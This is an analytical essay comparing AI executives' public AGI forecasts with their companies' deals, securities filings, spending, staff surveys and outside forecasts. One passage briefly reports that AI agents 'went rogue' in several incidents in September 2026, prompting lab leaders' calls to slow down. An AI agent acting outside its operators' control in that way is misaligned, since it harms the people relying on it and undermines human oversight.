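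### Amazon's $35 billion

In February 2026 The Information reported that Amazon might invest $15 billion in OpenAI at first and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or went public. The terms were still under negotiation, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard.

Amazon's filings confirm only part of this. GeekWire found that Amazon can buy the remaining shares at any time, and can be forced to buy them if OpenAI goes public or if a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurs. Amazon blacked out the definition of that event. Its commitment expires at the end of 2028.

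Altman's remarks on CNBC leave open whether AGI was the undisclosed milestone in the reported Amazon deal, though GeekWire took them as a sign that it was not. He said that OpenAI was "not doing new deals that, like, you know, stop when AGI gets reached". That rules out new deals like Microsoft's contract, which took rights away at AGI. He did not address deals that pay out at AGI, as the reported Amazon terms would have, so the report remains unconfirmed.

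If the hidden milestone is AGI, OpenAI has had a reason since February 2026 to say it has reached AGI, so the end of the Microsoft clause did not remove every contractual incentive to do so. The incentive would be worth less than Amazon's $35 billion payment, because OpenAI has to give Amazon shares in return. It would disappear if OpenAI went public first, because the listing would already have required Amazon to pay.

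### Meta

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg began talking about general intelligence well before his company changed its strategy. In January 2024 he said that Meta's long-term aim was to build it and release it openly. That July he published a letter in favor of open-weight models, in which he pointed out that Meta, unlike its closed competitors, didn't make its money selling access to models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was telling audiences that human-level AI would take years, if not a decade, and joked that Zuckerberg kept asking him how long.

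Meta's position worsened in April 2025, when its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers. In June it invested about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI, hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, and put him in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In July Zuckerberg wrote in another published letter that superintelligence was "now in sight", that the rest of the decade would probably be decisive, and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

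Zuckerberg still didn't name a year. In October 2025 he told investors that some people expected superintelligence in a few years and others in five, seven or more. He wanted Meta to build data centers early so that it would be ready for the most optimistic case. The next month LeCun announced that he would leave. In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, as Fortune reported, and kept the model closed. A personal agent, also called Muse, followed later in the year.

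Google is a useful comparison because, like Meta, it earns most of its revenue from advertising. Its leaders' AGI dates hardly changed over the same period, and Hassabis kept his estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. General progress in AI therefore doesn't easily explain why Zuckerberg began to sound much more urgent in the summer of 2025.

Competition for staff is a more plausible incentive here than competition for investors, because Meta was still paying for AI from its advertising profits when Zuckerberg wrote the July letter. It did need researchers. Meta was trying to hire them from OpenAI, Google and others that summer, reportedly with some pay packages of more than $100 million, and few of them would have wanted to join a company that seemed to have given up on building the most advanced AI.

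Meta's closed models came out too late to have caused the change in language. Nine months before Muse Spark came out, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was in sight. He may already have been planning to keep Meta's best models closed, since his letter hinted at it, but Meta was not yet selling a closed model.

Zuckerberg's definition of superintelligence suits Meta's business better than his timing does. He called his goal "personal superintelligence", which would help people pursue their own goals, and contrasted it with other companies' plans to automate all valuable work. Meta earns its money from people's attention and sells little office software. He could have used the same definition whether he expected superintelligence soon or much later.

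Much of the enormous difference between LeCun's statements from 2024 and Wang's from 2026 reflects a change of speaker at Meta. Zuckerberg's own statements changed less. He wanted general intelligence throughout, but after Llama 4 he talked about it with more urgency and was less enthusiastic about giving it away. He may have sincerely decided that AI was moving faster, in which case his beliefs changed the company's position and not the reverse.

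### xAI

xAI's position changed more than any other firm's. At the beginning of 2026 it was a private start-up. By July it belonged to SpaceX, a listed company that earned money by renting computers to xAI's competitors, including Anthropic. The listing and the rental business could each have made Musk more cautious about AGI dates, because shareholders can sue over false statements and the rental income doesn't depend on Grok catching up. But SpaceX also had a lot of debt and a share price to support, which gave him reasons to keep making bold predictions.

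His dates did not clearly lengthen:

| Milestone | Before xAI joined SpaceX | After SpaceX listed |
|---|---|---|
| AI that beats any one person | January 2026: by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | August 2026: superhuman at "anything digital" by the end of 2027 |
| AI that exceeds all of humanity | January 2026: 2030 or 2031 | July 2026: about five years, or 2031 |
| AGI with Grok 5 | October 2025: a 10% chance, and rising | September 2026: Grok 5 is the model to reach it |

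Musk gave the January forecasts at Davos, less than a month before the merger. His date for AI that exceeds all of humanity moved by at most a year over the next six months, and perhaps not at all. His April 2024 guess about AI's total computing pointed to around 2029. The milestone was slightly different, but the guess suggests that his date had already slipped by a year or two while xAI was private. The changes are too small and his estimates too rough to show that the listing had any effect.

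Musk became more confident in his claim about Grok 5 even as the model ran late. In August 2025, he had promised to release it by the end of that year.

OpenAI's leaders moved their AGI claims earlier during the same months. If technical progress should have moved Musk's dates earlier too, his unchanged dates could reflect slightly more caution after the listing. But OpenAI is a poor comparison, because its leaders kept changing what they meant by AGI and were preparing for a listing themselves.

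Musk's record at Tesla is more useful, because Tesla was already publicly traded when he made his predictions there. In 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he predicted more than a million self-driving taxis on the road the following year. Neither happened. Public shareholders didn't stop Musk from announcing early dates for self-driving cars, so there was little reason to expect them to stop him from doing so for AI.

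Renting out computers may have made Musk more willing to praise competitors, since a supplier loses little by praising its customers. At the full rate of $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic would pay $3.75 billion a quarter, about half of the third-quarter revenue of SpaceX's AI segment. When Musk launched Grok 4 in July 2025, he called it the smartest AI in the world. In September 2026 he placed xAI's current model behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI. But Grok 4 led several benchmarks when it came out and Grok 4.7 didn't, so he may just have been describing how the models compared each time.

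### The calls for a slowdown

In September 2026, leaders of the most advanced laboratories called for AI development to slow down after AI agents went rogue in several incidents. Amodei, among the most outspoken, told reporters on the day of the White House accord that the technology had "very real risks" and that people were still discussing how to address them, according to the Associated Press report *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Altman told CNBC the same day that OpenAI was "pacing" its progress, which sometimes meant not training a model. The day before, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model because of safety concerns.

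Both companies were preparing to list their shares at the time, when a company normally wants investors to expect rapid growth. A call to slow down therefore seems to go against their interests, which makes it more credible than another promise of AGI. The concern was also much older than the plans to list. In February 2023 OpenAI wrote that the most advanced laboratories might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing used for new models. That September, Anthropic published a policy of pausing training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities.

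A more suspicious reading is that a slowdown would help whoever is ahead. Imagine that the leader's best model scores 100 on some scale, a follower's scores 70, and each company gains five points a month. The follower is six months behind. The effect of a slowdown depends on its form:

| Rule | Effect on the leader |
|---|---|
| Both companies stop for a year | It keeps its six-month lead and sells the best model for a year without paying to replace it |
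| Neither may go above 110 | It reaches the limit in two months and the follower in eight, so its lead disappears |
| Only the leader stops | The follower catches up in six months |

A leader that cared only about its position would want everyone to stop at once. Stopping would also reduce its training costs shortly before investors examined its accounts. Amodei's hope for an extra year or two fits this motive as well as it fits a sincere one. OpenAI's proposal fits it less well, because step-by-step limits on AI's intelligence would give followers a chance to catch up at every step. OpenAI could still keep its lead if it was always the first to show that its safeguards worked.

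A company's decision to slow only itself is better evidence that it is alarmed. Halting its own rollout probably hurt OpenAI. But outsiders can't see which models it would otherwise have trained, and releasing an unsafe model just before going public could have hurt it more.

OpenAI's history also counts against the suspicion that it wants a pause to protect its lead. In March 2023 thousands of people, including Musk, signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI was further ahead then than in 2026, so a general pause would have protected a larger lead. Altman didn't support the letter, saying it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Musk was starting xAI that same month and stood to gain from a limit that let him catch up. Being ahead was therefore not enough to make OpenAI want a pause. By 2026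 its models were far more capable and had caused real incidents, but it was also about to sell shares.

Incentives can also explain the opposite behavior. 新智元 argued in August that Altman had to invoke AGI before OpenAI's listing, because a profitable rival worth twice as much, presumably Anthropic, would already be publicly traded by then. If so, the listing should have made him speed up. If a theory can attribute both a race to AGI and a call for delay to the same share sale, it can't be tested until someone specifies which of them investors reward.

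Meta had already been publicly traded for 14 years and was behind the leaders. Zuckerberg distanced the company from the calls to slow down, although he also came up with the idea for the White House accord. Gold (2026) reports in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* that he began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. A company that is behind has good reason to reject a pause that would keep it there and to prefer audits that let it keep building. Arthur Mensch, whose company Mistral is also behind, dismissed American warnings too. This pattern fits the suspicion that companies' statements serve their commercial interests, but it would also appear if the people with the most capable models had seen more to worry them.

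## Securities filings and spending compared with public talk

An executive who gives an early AGI date in an interview rarely faces consequences if it is wrong. But a company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, the document it publishes when it offers shares for sale, and it can lose billions of dollars if it builds data centers for demand that never comes. If executives name dates they don't believe in, they should be more cautious in legal documents than in interviews, and their companies should spend less than they would if they expected AGI by those dates. Both comparisons are indirect evidence of belief, because lawyers shape the filings and a company's cash limits its spending.

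### When a forecast can bring a lawsuit

US law is more lenient toward forecasts than toward statements of fact, and showing that a forecast turned out to be wrong isn't enough to win a lawsuit. An investor who sues over a remark in an interview usually has to prove that it was false or misleading, that the speaker knew this or recklessly ignored it, that the remark mattered to investors, and that it caused a loss.

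In 1995 Congress created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, which gives listed companies extra protection against private lawsuits over their forecasts. It covers a company that identifies a forecast as one and adds meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Even without the warnings, the investor has to prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. If a chief executive said that AGI would arrive in 2028, an investor might need evidence such as an email in which the executive admitted not believing it.

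The safe harbor doesn't cover initial public offerings, where liability is also stricter. Investors can sue the company over an important false statement in the prospectus without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Courts still protect forecasts that come with specific warnings. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2015 that a sincere opinion isn't false just because events prove it wrong, which helps explain why prospectuses use the words "we believe" so often. But a company can be liable if it didn't hold the opinion or if it left out facts that undermined it.

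US law also requires a prospectus to list risk factors. These inform investors about what could go wrong and protect the company from later lawsuits, according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). Because of that protection, a company has little reason to leave a risk out, and it would probably include the same warning whether it thought the chance of failure was 5% or 60%. Gloomy risk factors are therefore weak evidence that executives privately doubt what they say in public.

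### SpaceX's prospectus and Musk's remarks

SpaceX published its prospectus in May 2026, when neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had gone public. *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks* (Swift, 2026) describes it as the first disclosure of this kind from a major generative AI platform. According to its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors*, SpaceX was offering about 556 million shares at an expected price of $135 each, which comes to $75 billion.

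In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (June 1, 2026), SpaceX told investors that it believed AI was "rapidly converging toward AGI". It described AGI as the point where human cognitive abilities "can be replicated and scaled at machine speeds". Elsewhere in the filing, it referred more cautiously to AGI's "potential emergence". Neither passage gives a year.

SpaceX gave dates for other things. It expected its Starship rocket to start delivering payloads to orbit in the second half of 2026, and it planned to launch the first satellites that run AI as early as 2028. The prospectus's long glossary defines a "Kardashev Type II" civilization (one that uses the entire energy output of its star) but not AGI.

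| Subject | Musk in public | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that beats any one person | January 2026: by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | AI is "rapidly converging toward AGI"; no year |
| AI that goes beyond human thought | January 2026: exceeds all of humanity in 2030 or 2031 | Will "likely surpass unaided human cognition"; no year |
| Grok 5 | October 2025: a 10% chance of AGI; September 2026: the model to reach it | In training; the next models "could represent a step change" in reasoning |
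| AI data centers in space | January 2026: the cheapest place for AI within two to three years | First satellites as early as 2028; may never be commercially viable |

If the incentive explanation is right, executives should be bolder in conversation than in documents that carry legal liability, and Musk was bolder in conversation about AGI dates. But an executive who sincerely believed such dates would show the same difference if their lawyers were careful about filings. SpaceX may also have had no company forecast to publish, because the dates were Musk's personal predictions.

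The sale is also evidence against the simplest version of the theory, that companies announce early dates because they need money. SpaceX has probably never needed investors' confidence more than in those weeks, yet it described AGI to them without saying when it would arrive. It may not have needed to give a date, because prospective buyers could easily find Musk's dates elsewhere.

SpaceX's prospectus is closer to Musk's public statements about data centers in space than its risk factors alone suggest. In February, Musk said that space-based AI was "obviously the only way to scale". In April, Reuters saw an excerpt from the risk factors and called it "far more cautious" than Musk's public vision. But the promotional part of the June prospectus made almost the same claim as Musk, calling the Sun's energy "the only truly scalable solution" to the shortage of power on Earth. Much of the contrast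 is therefore between the risk factors and the promotional part of the same document. A study that compared executives' interviews only with risk factors would find a large gap at nearly every company.

The threat of a lawsuit may also have restrained SpaceX less than it would most companies. Its bylaws require arbitration for certain claims, and the company warned that this could limit shareholders' ability to pursue them.

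SpaceX was much bolder about the size of its market, estimating that its AI businesses could address $26.5 trillion, including $22.7 trillion for business applications. If these figures refer to yearly sales, as such estimates usually do, the total is nearly as large as the annual output of the US economy and more than 8,000 times the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's AI segment. Businesses seem unlikely to spend that much on AI unless it does a large share of the work they now pay people to do.

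The market estimate therefore contains something close to an AGI forecast, but without a date that SpaceX could miss. The company said it relied partly on outside projections of data center demand and warned in the risk factors that its assumptions might be wrong. Axios judged that the share sale depended much more on expected growth than on the existing business. Reuters' *SpaceX IPO filing lays bare losses and Musk control* adds that SpaceX was counting on dominating markets and technologies that don't exist yet.

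OpenAI and Anthropic would make a better test than SpaceX, because Altman and Amodei have given dates for their own companies' models. The companies' lawyers would have to decide whether a prospectus should repeat those dates, soften them or leave them out. Fraud laws also apply to private share sales, but outsiders rarely see what a company tells investors in private.

### What established companies tell shareholders

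Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet have been listed for decades, so the safe harbor covers their forecasts. Fear of lawsuits can't fully explain why Nadella and Jassy avoid AGI dates. Jassy gave investors a forecast about competing models on an earnings call, though it could prove wrong just as an AGI date could. Zuckerberg also discussed superintelligence with Meta's investors, but he cited only other people's dates.

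These companies have long treated AI partly as an ordinary business risk in their annual reports. Microsoft began warning shareholders in 2018 that flawed AI could damage its reputation, and Alphabet added a similar warning early the next year. These warnings concern products that customers already use, and they would make sense whether AGI was three years away or 30.

The accounts are more revealing in one respect, because a company has to estimate how long its computers will stay useful. A company that spends $6 billion on servers deducts $1 billion a year from its profits if it expects them to last six years, and $1.2 billion if it expects them to last five. In its annual report for 2024, Amazon cut the expected life of some servers and networking equipment from six years to five, citing the faster development of technology, particularly AI. At about the same time, Meta lengthened its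 estimate for some servers to five and a half years.

This is the reverse of what their leaders' public statements would suggest. Jassy gives no AGI date, while Zuckerberg wrote six months later that superintelligence was in sight. Amazon's change also lowered its reported profits, so it is unlikely to have been a sales pitch. But the estimates depend on how a company uses its equipment as well as on how fast AI improves, since old chips can keep running simple tasks for years after better ones come out. The figures show only that Amazon expected some hardware to go out of date sooner, not that it expected AGI.

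### Do companies spend as if AGI were close?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a combined $730 billion or so on buildings and equipment in 2026. The April 2026 RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats this kind of spending as an "implicit forecast", because companies lose money if they are wrong. For comparison, it cites Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, which tried to give computers common sense. Cyc received about $500 million over ten years, less than the four companies planned to spend per day in 2026.

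| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Date from its chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion | None |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | AGI slightly after 2030 |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | None |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | None of his own |
| SpaceX | Up to $88 billion | Superhuman at "anything digital" by the end of 2027 |

SpaceX has announced the earliest AGI date and plans to spend the least, but it is also much smaller than the other companies and is spending more relative to its size. In the third quarter, its AI segment spent about $2.20 on capital projects for every dollar of revenue, while Alphabet as a whole spent 40 cents.

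The hyperscalers' budgets suggest that their leaders expect more from AI than their cautious language implies. If equipment lasts about five years, a company that spends $220 billion has to earn back $44 billion a year, on top of what it pays for electricity and staff. The real figure is lower because some of the money goes to buildings, which last longer. Someone who thought AI was about to stop improving would be reckless to spend this much. On this view, Jassy's and Nadella's spending reflects forecasts that they don't announce.

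Cloud companies could justify their spending without AGI as long as they believe customers will keep paying for AI, which customers might do even if AGI were decades away. Jassy said in October that Amazon still couldn't meet demand, and he expected ordinary business software to start relying heavily on AI as well. If he is right, models only somewhat better than today's could keep Amazon's data centers busy.

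A company might also build for AGI even if it thinks AGI probably won't come soon. Suppose new data centers cost $100 billion. If AGI arrives by 2030, they will be worth $300 billion. If it doesn't, they will be worth $70 billion for advertising and ordinary cloud services. A company that sees only a 20% chance of early AGI would expect them to be worth $116 billion on average (20% of $300 billion plus 80% of $70 billion), so it should build. This is close to Zuckerberg's reason for building data centers early. An outsider who saw only the construction might wrongly conclude that the company expected AGI by 2030.

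The RAND review points out that a company may also invest because it would be badly hurt if a rival reached transformative AI first, even if it has no firm view of when that will happen. Spending is therefore good evidence that hyperscalers take AI seriously, but weak evidence of when they expect AGI.

### When forecasts and investment support each other

The RAND review also warns of a "circularity" between corporate forecasts and investment. The companies that invest the most are often those making the most aggressive claims about timing. Their forecasts help justify the investment, and people then cite the investment as evidence for the forecasts, so neither is independent evidence for the other.

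The biggest spenders in the table aren't the companies with the boldest dates. But predictions and spending can also reinforce each other across several companies. A challenger says that AGI is near, and investors give it money. It uses the money, or the promise of more, to order computing from a cloud company. The cloud company builds data centers to fill the order and tells its shareholders that demand is strong. Journalists then report that even the cautious cloud companies are spending as if AGI were close, which makes it easier for the challenger to raise more money.

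OpenAI accounted for almost half of Microsoft's unfilled cloud orders early in 2026. To the extent that Microsoft was building for those orders, its spending reflected Altman's expectations more than Nadella's. Treating Altman's forecasts and Microsoft's data centers as separate signs that AGI will come early would therefore count much of the same evidence twice.

Some cloud demand comes from ordinary businesses that want chatbots and coding tools, but some comes from laboratories whose plans depend on rapid progress. If investors stopped believing in those plans, the laboratories might be unable to pay for what they had ordered. This weakens the argument that cloud demand justifies the spending even without AGI.

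An early AGI forecast that helps a company raise money may still prove correct, because the company spends that money on chips and researchers, which may bring AGI closer. An exaggerated forecast could partly fulfill itself this way, even if the executive who made it didn't believe it at the time.

### Why Anthropic doesn't buy more computing

In February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Amodei that if he expected AI as capable as a Nobel Prize winner around 2026 or 2027, Anthropic seemed to have every reason to buy as much computing power as it could. Amodei replied that he was confident the technical milestone would come soon but less sure when it would produce income, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune describes Anthropic's spending plans as cautious compared with those of the hyperscalers.

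Amodei describes a data center full of such AI as a "country of geniuses". Founderboat (2026), a site that summarizes interviews, quotes him as saying that a company that bought enough computing for this AI to arrive in mid-2027 would go bankrupt if it arrived in mid-2028. He also expected the economy to absorb the technology slowly, and compared this with the slow progress against polio, which still exists about 50 years after the vaccine.

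Dario Amodei's numbers came from Anthropic's own growth. The company's revenue rose from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. Another two years of tenfold growth would bring it to about $1 trillion in 2027. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't really understand the risks* reports his example of buying $1 trillion of computing that starts at the end of 2027. He said nothing could save the company if revenue reached only $800 billion. If revenue grew fivefold in each of the two years, it would reach only $250 billion. Amodei guessed that tenfold growth would start to level off during 2026, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*.

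A smaller example shows why a company might spend less than its own forecast seems to require. Suppose a laboratory has $20 billion in cash and must order next year's computing now, and cannot cancel the order. It needs 80 cents of computing for every dollar of sales. If powerful AI arrives when the laboratory forecasts, customers will want to buy $100 billion of its services next year. If it arrives a year late, they will want only $30 billion.

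| Computing ordered | Powerful AI arrives on time | Powerful AI arrives a year late |
|---|---|---|
| $80 billion | Sales of $100 billion, profit of $20 billion | Sales of $30 billion, loss of $50 billion: bankrupt |
| $40 billion | Sales of $50 billion, profit of $10 billion | Sales of $30 billion, loss of $10 billion: survives with $10 billion |

If the laboratory is 90% sure that powerful AI will arrive on time, the larger order earns more on average, $13 billion against $8 billion. But it carries a 10% chance of bankruptcy, because a delay of only a year would bankrupt the laboratory before the high sales came. A laboratory that took the same risk every year would have a 41% chance of going bankrupt within five years. A laboratory could therefore be very confident in an early date and still place the smaller order.

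A one-year error is also quite likely. In the same interview with Patel, Amodei said that the technology had advanced about as he expected over the previous three years, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". A forecast with that margin of error can help a government plan for AI, but it is too imprecise for a company that has committed its entire future income.

Anthropic's restrained spending is thus poor evidence that Amodei doubts his own dates, because a company's budget depends on how large a mistake it could survive as well as on what it believes. A hyperscaler with the same beliefs could spend more, since a company as profitable as Microsoft can survive losing $50 billion. This may be why the companies that say the least about AGI spend the most.

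Amodei's explanation also suited Anthropic because it made a smaller budget look prudent, and he suggested that some competitors didn't understand the risks they were taking. OpenAI, the other challenger, planned to spend far more on computing, although its target date for an automated researcher was later than Amodei's date for powerful AI. The milestones differed, but the comparison makes it hard to infer a company's date from its budget.

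Anthropic's contract to rent computing from SpaceX fits his reasoning well. It covers about 325,000 Nvidia chips and runs until May 2029, at a full price of about $44 billion from July 2026 onward. But after the first three months, either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to only about three months' rent at a time. If demand came a year late, Anthropic could give the chips back. The tradeoff is that SpaceX could also take them away when Anthropic needed them most.

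The same clause makes SpaceX's side of the deal harder to interpret. Renting so many chips to a competitor looks odd for a company whose leader expects its next model to reach AGI, especially since it told investors that computing power would decide who leads in AI. But SpaceX also said that it had enough capacity left for its own models, and it could reclaim the chips within a few months. It has less freedom as a customer, because it has signed multi-year contracts with other cloud companies that it can't cancel and has to pay for even if it doesn't use the computers.

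## Announced dates against outside forecasts and events

Budgets and legal filings are only indirect evidence of what people at AI companies expect. Researchers have also surveyed employees and outside forecasters, and some of the dates executives predicted have passed, so those predictions can be checked.

### What Anthropic's employees expect

In August 2026, Anthropic asked its staff and a large sample of US adults mostly the same questions about the future of AI. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

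A Korean summary of the study, 박정환's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes the method. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an online panel that people choose to join, and weighted their answers to match the US population. At Anthropic, 1,334 people from all departments answered an internal poll. Both groups estimated when AI would be able to do eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone used it for them.

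| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| AI able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030 | 5% (workers) | Over half |
| A task already takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |
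| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The percentages exclude adults who chose "don't know", who made up between 12% and 21% depending on the question. Counting them as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34% and widen the gap.

Nonresponse is a bigger problem for the company poll than for the opt-in panel, which has no response rate in the usual sense. Employees who are excited about AI may be more likely to answer. If only a third of the staff had answered, and half of the rest agreed that AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, the figure for the whole company would be 64%, still far above the public's.

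The 91% figure doesn't confirm Amodei's date. He expects powerful AI around 2026 or 2027, but the question was about 2030, so an employee who thinks he is two years too early would still have answered yes. The question was also about a single discovery, which is less demanding than AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields.

The survey does make one version of the incentive explanation less likely. If Amodei were inventing early dates for investors, the people who see the same internal results should be much more skeptical than he is, and most of them aren't. But many of them hold shares, and they answered while Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it is now a $1 trillion public company and describes a workforce that includes both "IPO hopefuls" and effective altruists, members of a movement that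 has long worried about AI. An employee has little reason to mislead investors in an internal poll, but the prospect of getting rich can make someone sincerely optimistic.

Selection alone could also produce the gap. To turn 39% into 91%, people who expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 would have to be about 16 times as likely to work at Anthropic as people who don't. But Anthropic hires mostly from people who already work with AI. If 70% of them expect such a discovery, those who do would need to be only about four times as likely to join and stay as those who don't. Anthropic could test this by comparing employees who joined in different years, or who own very different numbers of shares.

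Sacher and colleagues think the two groups have had different experiences of AI. The groups largely agreed on what AI could do at the time of the survey, and in both, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. But employees work with AI far more intensively. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents there worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, and that individual employees produced more after adopting new AI tools.

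Morning Consult repeated the survey in late September with 7,613 adults, and the share who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra between the two surveys, so the public may have been learning what insiders already knew. The many alarming news stories about AI in September could also have raised the share.

### Forecasters outside the companies

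The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. It also surveys superforecasters, who have been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly about geopolitics. In a round from April 20 to May 11, 2026, it asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

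The institute defined AGI strictly. A commercially available system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. AI could do most office work very well and still fail this test because it was bad at one profession or too expensive.

The dates also assume that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert thought was 80% likely. Someone who gave all the median answers would therefore see a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 (half of 80%) and 60% by 2065. The chance would reach 50% between 2050 and 2065, later than the headline date.

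A chief executive who names 2027 is usually giving a single best guess about an easier or vaguer milestone, so the gap between that date and an outside forecast of 2050 doesn't measure exaggeration. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* compared Zuckerberg's words with an earlier report from the expert panel, although he had not given a year.

Hassabis's forecast is easier to compare because he gave a probability. His 50% chance of AI with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade is far above what the median expert would give, and his milestone sounds at least as demanding. Google's forecast therefore differs from the outside panel's by much more than the few years separating it from Anthropic's. If market position matters, running an AI company at all may matter more than which company it is.

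Working in the industry doesn't seem to be enough to produce early dates, however. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, policy professionals and industry professionals in the panel's first three rounds. The experts took the work seriously, spending a median of 44 minutes on each survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). But LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which covers one of those rounds, lists only 57 of the 277 experts as coming from industry. With groups that small, the survey could easily miss a difference of 10 percentage points. The industry group could also combine people with different interests, such as someone who uses AI at a bank and an engineer at OpenAI.

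Older studies disagree about how much a forecaster's background matters. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. They found little difference between experts and non-experts, and more than a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years away. The research project AI Impacts later concluded that AI researchers, especially those working on AGI, probably expect it too early, possibly by decades, because optimists are more likely to enter the field. The institute may have found less difference between groups because it invited its panelists, whereas those predictions came from people who had chosen to publish them.

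### When outsiders learn what insiders know

Some people with no model to sell now expect AGI as early as the challengers do. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. They meant an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up. Until then, the group's most optimistic member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put even odds on this happening before 2029.

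Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts because of evidence from inside Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. As the information explanation predicts, the outside forecasters moved closer to the insiders' view after seeing some of the insiders' results.

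METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also thought much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, and would not have been surprised by a speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The group famous for the *AI 2027* scenario would also gain in reputation if the scenario came true.

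*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic all moved their dates later during 2025, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again in 2026. Amodei kept his date of 2026 or 2027 throughout. He may have had better evidence than they did, but it is also much harder for a chief executive whose company is raising billions to announce a delay than it is for a blogger.

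Public tests show rapid progress too. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons double about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks, and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

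Models did worse when METR tested their judgment. The models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The companies' own data also give a less dramatic picture. Naam (2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*) compared extrapolations of METR's results with figures OpenAI and Google had published on AI's performance on work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Everyday work is messier than a test, so some gap is unsurprising. But it is hard to see how publishing such modest figures would help OpenAI raise money, and the two companies' results were similar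 even though OpenAI is a challenger and Google a hyperscaler.

### Claims that have come due

The blogger jessicata reviews AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong. In her latest review, from around the start of 2026, she judged that most of the predictions about 2025 had overestimated progress. She also listed claims with later deadlines, some of which have now passed or are about to.

| Speaker | Claim | Deadline | Result |
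|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2024 | AI probably smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025 | First AI agents may "join the workforce" and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Agents arrived; effect on output unclear |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of the code | September 2025 at the latest | Missed on most readings |
| Julian Schrittwieser, Anthropic researcher, 2025 | Models working alone for eight hours | Mid-2026 | Met, if succeeding half the time counts |
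| Suleyman, Microsoft, 2025 | AI acting over "infinitely long time horizons" | End of 2026 | Almost certain to miss |
| Musk, 2025 | AI "smarter than any human at anything" | End of 2026 "for sure" | Almost certain to miss |

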